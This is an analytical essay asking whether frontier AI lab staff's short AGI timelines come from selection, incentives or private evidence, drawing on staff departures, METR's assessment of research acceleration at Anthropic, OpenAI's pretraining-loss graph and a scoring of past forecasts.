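Some people who leave one frontier lab join another. Jan Leike, who complained on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic the same month. A survey of all the frontier labs would still have covered him, though a survey of OpenAI alone would not. Some apparent selective attrition is therefore movement between labs, which can make their staffs' views differ without changing the average view across all the labs.

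Jacob Coxon left the industry when he resigned on September 8, 2026, aged 27, after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation thread, he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that senior people sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

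The replies from Coxon's former colleagues are the most useful evidence in this episode. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote the next day that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". Coxon and these two colleagues who stayed therefore hold similar views about the technology, but disagree about whether someone with those views should keep building it.

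None of them gave a date for human-level AI in these exchanges. A person who says AI could kill everyone by 2030 must think very powerful AI is possible by then, but might put the chance at only one in five. Such statements are better evidence that the person considers a wide range of dates possible, including worryingly early ones, than that their median estimate is 2029.

Coxon's account of his colleagues helps explain why more people with his beliefs don't leave. He told Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that many of them had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. This also fits Hubinger's position, and it implies that expecting danger soon can keep people at a lab as well as drive them out.

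Robinson resigned for reasons that depend much less on timelines. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and he complained that the company's sprint from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson argued that releasing systems and then fixing their problems guarantees periodic failures, which get larger as the systems become more capable. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could make the same argument, so leaving over safety doesn't by itself show that he expects AGI soon. The same goes for Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Someone could hold that view even if they expected the race to take decades.

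In October 2026 the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called for more such departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, including access to far more information and resources than the public has, but argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough to justify staying. He also used the letter to advertise LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which needs the same people. If many staff followed his advice, the labs would mainly lose people who think advanced AI is close and dangerous, and the remaining staff's forecasts would probably be later and less alarming on average.

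Bengio writes that he told himself for years that any catastrophic risks were remote, because he needed to believe it to keep doing the work he loved. ChatGPT made that belief impossible for him to sustain. His attachment to the work had lengthened his timelines, and a similar attachment could do the same to a lab employee who would have to quit if the danger were near. Outsiders usually suspect the opposite bias in lab staff, that pay and enthusiasm shorten their timelines.

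### Do former staff keep their short timelines?

If short timelines came mostly from the influence of colleagues and pay, they should lengthen after people leave. Few former employees have published a timeline both before and after leaving, so the comparison has to rest partly on what they said about how they arrived at their timelines.

| Person | Left | Stated reason | View before leaving | View after leaving |
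|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Meta, November 2025 | To build AI by another method | AGI "clearly not in the next 5 years" | Superintelligence possibly not in his lifetime |
| François Chollet | Google, November 2024 | To pursue AGI through program synthesis | Language models cannot scale to AGI | AGI, or major progress toward it, around 2030 |
| Jerry Tworek | OpenAI, January 2026 | To do research that is hard to do there | Once thought scaled reinforcement learning led directly to AGI | AGI likely by 2029, with new methods |
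| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Lost trust in the company's handling of AGI | Rapid progress to 2026 (written before he joined) | Even odds of AGI by 2027, later revised to around 2030 |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Companies are racing irresponsibly | None known | AI could kill everyone by 2030 |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Culture is not careful enough | None known | None known |

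Kokotajlo and Tworek had short timelines and still expect AGI by about 2030, while LeCun never had a short timeline and still doesn't. McGrew gives no date, but he has remained confident in the method since leaving his job. This counts against the crudest version of the idea that working at a lab shapes people's timelines, in which they repeat what their colleagues believe and stop when they leave.

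Of the former lab employees with dated forecasts, Kokotajlo has been out the longest. In June 2024, two months after leaving, he told the *New York Times* that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. By November 2025 his forecast had moved about three years later, to "around 2030", which is still a short timeline. Fading social influence would lengthen a forecast in this way, but Kokotajlo attributed the change to progress being somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, a scenario he and several others had published that April. Anyone could check from public results whether progress had been slower.

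Money is a poor explanation for why Kokotajlo and Coxon continued to think that AGI was close. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when refusing could have cost him his shares. Mills reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. But they are unusual. Many former employees keep shares that will be worth more if the lab succeeds, so they still have a financial interest in a short timeline. OpenAI has also dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, according to The Decoder, which would let people leave sooner with stock.

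A researcher who leaves a lab in San Francisco also often keeps the same friends, and may join a startup or a safety organization where nearly everybody expects AGI soon. Nolan reports that Coxon spoke at the November 2026 protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. The protesters disagree strongly with Anthropic's staff about what to do, but they are unlikely to talk him out of a short timeline. He would also find it embarrassing to withdraw the warning that made him famous. And only three months have passed since he left, which is little time for a belief to fade.

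Rapid public progress further weakens the test. If colleagues had shortened leavers' timelines by two years and that influence fades after they leave, while new models shorten everyone's timelines by two years, the leavers' forecasts will look stable. Only a comparison with similar people who never worked at a lab could reveal that the influence had faded. The best subjects would be little-known people, such as an engineer who sold her shares, moved to another city and now writes software for a hospital.

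### Which way do departures push?

Judging by the cases that made the news, departures make the average forecast among the remaining staff slightly later. LeCun is the only person in the table who clearly doubts that human-level AI is near. Kokotajlo, Coxon and Tworek all had short timelines when they left, and many of the safety staff who left OpenAI probably did too.

But those cases are a biased sample of leavers. An employee who resigns because AI might kill everyone will want to tell the public, while one who has concluded that the technology is overrated will usually take another job and say nothing. If only 5% of a company's 5,300 employees left in a year, that would be 265 people. The press might cover five of them, and the views of the other 260 could easily reverse the result.

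There are reasons to suspect that the people who leave frontier labs include more than their share of sceptics. Long hours are easier to bear for someone who thinks the work will transform the world within five years. Sceptics may also value unvested shares less, because they expect the price to fall. But a sceptic at a publicly traded company can stay, sell the shares as they vest, and leave the risk to optimists. High pay can also keep people of every opinion from leaving. Tworek called the pay "pretty crazy" and thought it made researchers unwilling to risk their jobs.

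Fear, by contrast, makes people with short timelines more likely to leave than colleagues who think the danger is decades away. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sought counseling or took time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. LeCun dismisses such fears as paranoia, but they can lead people to leave whether or not he is right. Labs also dismiss some staff. Bot Mutiny cites reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whatever the merits of that decision, it would have removed people from a group that probably has short timelines.

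The direction of the net effect is therefore unknown. Departures probably moved Anthropic's 91% by a few points at most, because its staff more than doubles every year and even a large difference in leaving rates has little time to build up. Departures could matter considerably more at a slower-growing lab.

Anthropic could easily check whether sceptics are more likely to leave if it had kept its August 2026 survey answers linked to employee records, with an outside body holding the key. About 120 of the 1,334 respondents did not expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If 20% of them left within a year, compared with 10% of everyone else, the difference would have roughly a four in five chance of being statistically significant.

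## Do outsiders who see inside evidence come to agree with lab staff?

If lab staff have short timelines because of private evidence, outsiders who see that evidence should shorten their timelines too. Selection into the lab can't explain such a change in someone who never applied to one. If outsiders see all the evidence and keep their old forecasts, the staff's views probably depend on something else.

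A clean test, like a study of new recruits, would need forecasts the outsiders made before seeing the inside evidence, and a similar group that never saw it. No lab appears to have arranged one. But in November 2026 outsiders learned a good deal that two labs had kept private. A few evaluators published their conclusions about many internal records Anthropic had shown them, and OpenAI published one graph.

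### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, staff of the evaluator METR worked at Anthropic to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR says the evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would perform.

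METR's evaluators did not see all the inside evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. The evaluators therefore knew how those models scored but lacked the staff's daily experience of working with them.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They based this partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

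The interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may reflect earlier scores that understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

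METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

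METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it.

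### Did the evaluators change their minds?

METR does not appear to have published forecasts its staff made before and after the project, so the closest evidence is secondhand. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and was surprised to find it. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If he is right about METR, outsiders moved toward lab staff's view because of what they saw inside the lab, as the private-evidence explanation predicts.

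One outsider said beforehand what would be persuasive, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The post is titled *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models.) The post also suggested that a third party should survey or interview Anthropic's staff, which METR later did on a small scale. Committing in advance is useful because it makes the evidence harder to explain away later.

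METR had also shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May 2026, it reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research (METR, 2026). METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from elsewhere, but found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the survey's sample was too small and its framing poor, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately anyway.

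By autumn METR and Anthropic largely agreed about the pace. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A factor of 2 was part of an early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed that threshold.

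Despite the company's estimate, individual staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. So part of the agreement between the evaluators and staff was that both were unsure.

In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A 12-fold speedup sounds inconsistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted report, suggests why it might not be. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes progress to more computing power for training and better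 methods that get more out of it. If each used to contribute half and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, with output growing as the square root of each, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times as much. That is close to the 12 in the polls, but every step is uncertain, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

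### Outsiders who saw only the conclusions

Better before-and-after records exist for people who read METR's public report. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, published forecasts in August 2026 and new ones on November 10. Both predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had earlier given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors now thought it would probably happen in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and names METR's report as the biggest single reason. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up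 progress as much as they now inferred.

Others also shortened their timelines. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, reports a "strong update towards shorter timelines". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many sceptics remain.

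Mowshowitz found it odd that so many people were surprised, since lab staff had long said their private information pointed to short timelines. But it was reasonable to discount those claims, because labs may attract people who would have made them without such information. METR's staff seem to have been more willing to report finding little acceleration, so their conclusion is stronger evidence than the same statement from a lab employee.

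Skeptics could explain the public data in other ways. The blogger nostalgebraist, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that the pace of frontier progress had already roughly doubled in 2024, around the time models trained to reason at length arrived. That change was mostly OpenAI's, and nothing similar happened at Anthropic until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic had reached the same turning point later. If AI research agents had added a second doubling, one might expect the industry as a whole to have sped up twice, but it had not. Epoch AI also dates the earlier acceleration to around the time reasoning models appeared, although one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration.

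Another commenter in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it fitted a single jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Scores for unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible to METR than a jump alone. Including those models raised the estimate only modestly, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had already published to about 1.9. If private evidence strongly favours one explanation of the speed-up, it must be mostly in the part that Anthropic redacted.

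### OpenAI's graph

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, which its own researchers had been able to follow for years. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability p, its loss on that piece is −ln p. OpenAI reported the average over many pieces. It tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training.

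METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), appeared two days later. It reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterward.

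The earlier, flatter part of the record may reveal more about selection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI researchers who tracked loss over those years had reason to lengthen their timelines, at least if they expected larger and better pretraining to lead to AGI. They also saw the early reasoning models, which gave them reason to shorten them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. A 2024 survey of OpenAI's staff would show whether their forecasts responded to signs of slow progress as well as fast progress, but none seems to be public.

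Outsiders disagree about what the later part means. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the record, he suggested that AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up. The company was widely known to have struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and an attentive outsider could have guessed at the curve without seeing it.

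There are doubts about the measurement too. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the sample of code is small. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his own company's curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The capability indices also don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing at length before they answer, which loss on a single piece of text can't capture.

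It is hard to find a forecaster who changed a predicted date because of OpenAI's graph. Mowshowitz took it as further evidence that progress was accelerating, and much of the discussion was about whether labs should use loss to set limits on training. Even a clear shift in forecasts would be hard to interpret, because the graph came out 17 days after METR's report on Anthropic, when many people had just revised their views.

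### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind, by contrast, examined its own evidence and found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. When its new model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the lab attributed the result to more computing power and organizational investment.

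In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). DeepMind had released several models since October, so the facts may have changed. But until DeepMind publishes an updated index, the October account deserves more weight because it included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview when the company had new products to promote.

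Whichever account is right, short timelines at DeepMind can't all come from private evidence that AI research is accelerating. Shane Legg had expected AGI in the 2020s since before the company existed, and as recently as October the lab had measured no such acceleration.

### Evaluators choose their jobs too

METR's staff don't work for Anthropic, but they are self-selected too, since someone who thinks dangerous AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career testing for it. METR's evaluators probably had shorter timelines than most people with similar technical skills before they arrived at Anthropic, and those who worked on this project may have been the ones most interested in acceleration.

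A dispute in 2025 showed how such selection can arise. Several people had left Epoch AI, which publishes forecasts and data about AI, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Some critics in the effective altruism movement thought Epoch should have been more careful to hire people who would not go on to speed up AI. Someone who disagreed replied that an organization that hires forecasters for their belief in short timelines will only hear the opinions it hired for. One of the critics denied having proposed that. Another person suggested hiring people with a range of timelines and setting firm norms about conflicts of interest. The person who had disagreed with the critics objected that strong norms would also keep nonconformists away.

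Screening for concern about risk would tend to select for short timelines at Epoch, as it would at a lab. One of Mechanize's founders has said that AGI is 30 to 40 years away. If Epoch had screened out people likely to found a company like Mechanize, it would have excluded this founder, whose timeline was among the longer ones on its staff.

Selection of this kind mostly affects the views evaluators start with. It can't easily explain why the evidence would surprise them, so METR's reported change of mind is better evidence than its agreement with Anthropic. However, starting views also affect how people read ambiguous evidence, and METR says much of what it saw was ambiguous. Its disagreements with Anthropic partly fit this worry. In May it faulted the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and in November it thought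 the company might already have crossed its threshold. Both times, METR took acceleration more seriously than Anthropic had in its published reports. But METR gave little weight to the staff surveys and polls, which an evaluator looking for acceleration would have been tempted to accept.

The evaluators also spent eleven weeks talking to people who believed in rapid progress, and relied on them to explain what the numbers meant. New employees experience a stronger form of the same influence. The next assessment would be more convincing if the team included, say, an economist who expects a shortage of computing power to hold back AI research, especially if everyone recorded an estimate on the first day.

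### From a pace to a date

METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not when they will reach human level. Suppose an outsider expected human-level AI in 20 years at the old rate of progress, while lab staff, who have already allowed for the acceleration, expect it in 5. If the outsider now accepts that the pace has permanently doubled, those 20 years of progress will take 10, which closes half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. At 1.3 times the old pace, the outsider's forecast would be about 15 years. At 3 times, the top of METR's range, it would be just under 7, so the outsider still would not reach the staff's forecast from the faster pace alone.

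The result changes considerably if the acceleration compounds. If the pace has already doubled and keeps doubling every year, the same 20 years of progress takes only about three. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year depends on this kind of compounding. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

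In an earlier version of his post, Davidson argues from the report that if more research labour has already doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing power for experiments can't be as severe a limit as some economists have argued. The limit could still become that severe later, which he had always considered the more plausible version of the argument. He therefore changed his mind strongly about how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately about whether progress will then speed up until it reaches superintelligence.

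Forecasters who accept METR's estimate can still give different dates. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods on METR's findings and other data from Anthropic. Their main model, restricted to scenarios that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. When they instead extended the trend in staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, they got mid-2028.

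These dates are also for a machine that does AI research, where computers can check many of the results. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, but human-level AI would also have to do work where it is unclear what to try next or whether an attempt succeeded. If AI is still improving at such work at the old rate, that rate will determine when human-level AI arrives, and the outsider's estimate of 20 years might hardly change.

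## Have the scaling believers been right so far?

The best reply to worries about selection is that labs may have selected people with good judgement. By 2020 anyone could read the published scaling curves. Most researchers who saw them carried on with their own work, while a few concluded that larger language models would become good at many things and joined the companies building them. If those few were right for good reasons, labs now employ an unusual number of people who read public evidence about AI well (selection on judgement). In that case, an outsider who discounts their forecasts because they believed in scaling all along would be ignoring the people who anticipated the progress of the last few years.

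The argument fails if the believers were merely optimistic about a technology that happened to advance quickly. Optimists and good judges are hard to tell apart while progress is fast, because both predict fast progress. But an optimist's predicted dates should nearly always be too early, while a good judge's should sometimes be too early and sometimes too late. A good judge should also make more accurate predictions than people who know as much but expect less progress, and should admit when a prediction was wrong.

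### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* evaluates the forecast on the most charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code.

Even on that reading he was too early. Redwood estimates, partly from private conversations with employees, that a little over seven months later AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share would also be closer to 90% if it included throwaway scripts, but few people would understand the forecast that way. The forecast was further off for the industry as a whole. When The Information asked Anthropic's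 chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, it gave an F and estimated from industry surveys that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that reached production.

The twelve-month forecast came closer. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a lower, more official figure. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production in mid-2026, although the headline gives the larger number. AI was therefore probably not writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, though Amodei had only said that it might be.

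The share rose quickly, even though the predictions missed. It was low before Claude Code launched in February 2025, and by that autumn it was 50%. A forecast of 5% would have been off by 45 percentage points, and Amodei's was off by 40.

Amodei's response to the miss is more worrying. That autumn he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether AI really wrote 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said that it did on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood's author concludes that Amodei's offhand statements deserve little trust where he has an incentive to make progress look fast. The author also estimates that Amodei's wording implied a roughly 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. The author had expected a miss, and would have given it a little over twice the probability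 that Amodei did. That difference is real but small, and it would take several such misses to show that someone is a poor forecaster.

### Other forecasts that have come due

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor scored a collection of dated forecasts by people inside and outside the labs. Most of the forecasts about 2025 predicted more progress than occurred. Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, had said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year. Aidan McLau, who was working at OpenAI by spring 2025, had given a 60% chance that one of the company's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize) in 2025, but none did.

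Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that they had not. The skeptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would be able to do more than four of the hard tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025.

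Forecasts for 2026 have done better. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, expected models to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of the year, and for software tasks they do. OpenAI forecast that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond, which was too cautious. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists some of the year's results, including disproofs of two conjectures that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In July Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a certain kind of function can be reversed.

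| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed: about 50% at Anthropic a month later, by Redwood Research's estimate |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code | March 2026 | Probably missed, but close at Anthropic |
| Altman, January 2025 | Agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output | End of 2025 | Missed, according to Newport |
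| Musk, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
| McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an o-series model solves a Millennium problem | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Schrittwieser, 2025 | Models work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Correct for software |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI can make very small discoveries | 2026 | Correct, and too cautious |

All five missed predictions were too early, as one would expect from optimists. But the table is a poor sample. Taylor acknowledges that public predictions usually skew early, so the table is missing staff with less striking and perhaps better forecasts. Most of the people in the table also run companies that need investors.

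The table also leaves out the best forecast by anyone who later joined a lab, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026. It correctly predicted huge spending and everyday AI assistants. Kokotajlo had no company to promote, so his story is better evidence of judgement than anything a chief executive said in 2025. However, people still discuss it partly because it came true.

The most important forecasts are still unresolved. Amodei said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, and Altman expects AGI before Donald Trump's second term ends. The year Shane Legg considered most likely has passed, but we are still within his forecast range. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that, given the range of outcomes he sees, he is willing to look silly if his warnings prove wrong. That is reasonable for someone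 forecasting in probabilities, but it also means that no single outcome can refute him.

### How fast did outsiders expect mathematics to fall?

The labs' critics often point to the early dates in the table. In mathematics, informed outsiders have mostly made the opposite mistake.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult unpublished problems, in November 2024. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest might remain beyond AI for several more years. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder fourth tier of 50 problems, most of which came from professors and postdoctoral researchers who had each spent weeks on a small piece of research. It warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The Chinese technology writer henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that the top score on this tier rose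 from about 5% at launch to 97.6% fourteen months later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved that score and solved the last problem that had defeated every model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Outsiders' forecasts for the easier three tiers were also too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. A model that solves nearly all of the hardest tier can presumably pass 75% on the others, four years earlier than the median expert expected. In a later round of the same panel, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard competitive programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the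 survey closed.

People betting play money did no better. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of the year. They still gave it 4% in May, when less time remained. Their mistake may have been partly about the test. An audit in June led Epoch to correct 12 of the 50 problems and remove seven others. If the original answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%.

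The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. That is about 6% for 2026 if the chance was the same every year. By September 2026, according to henry, GPT-6 Astra was solving Millennium problems. McLau's forecast of 2025 was off by less than a year, while an expert who thought 2035 was the most likely date was off by nine years.

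No lab appears to have published its staff's predictions, so it is unclear whether lab staff would have forecast FrontierMath better than the panel. The panel provides only weak evidence. Its 76 industry experts included 20 from five leading AI companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If such people read public evidence unusually well, the industry group should have expected faster progress than the panel's economists and policy researchers. But statistically significant differences between expert groups appeared in 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. Since three quarters of the industry group worked outside those companies, the group average could have hidden a real advantage among lab staff.

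A list of solved problems also makes AI look more successful at mathematics than it is. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Tao's remark that people announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems AI has tried. They therefore gave five models the same 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

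### Experts against superforecasters

A 2022 forecasting tournament is the best test of whether knowing about AI helped people predict it. Between June and October, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts about threats to humanity, along with some short-term questions on technology. The experts had studied AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and most did not work at frontier labs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reviews the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.

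Four of them were about tests of AI. Three used the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
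|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts were closer every time. This fits the argument that people who follow AI closely foresee more of what is coming. It also suggests that an outsider in 2022 would have made better forecasts by moving toward the believers' view, although the tournament had no group of lab staff with which to confirm this.

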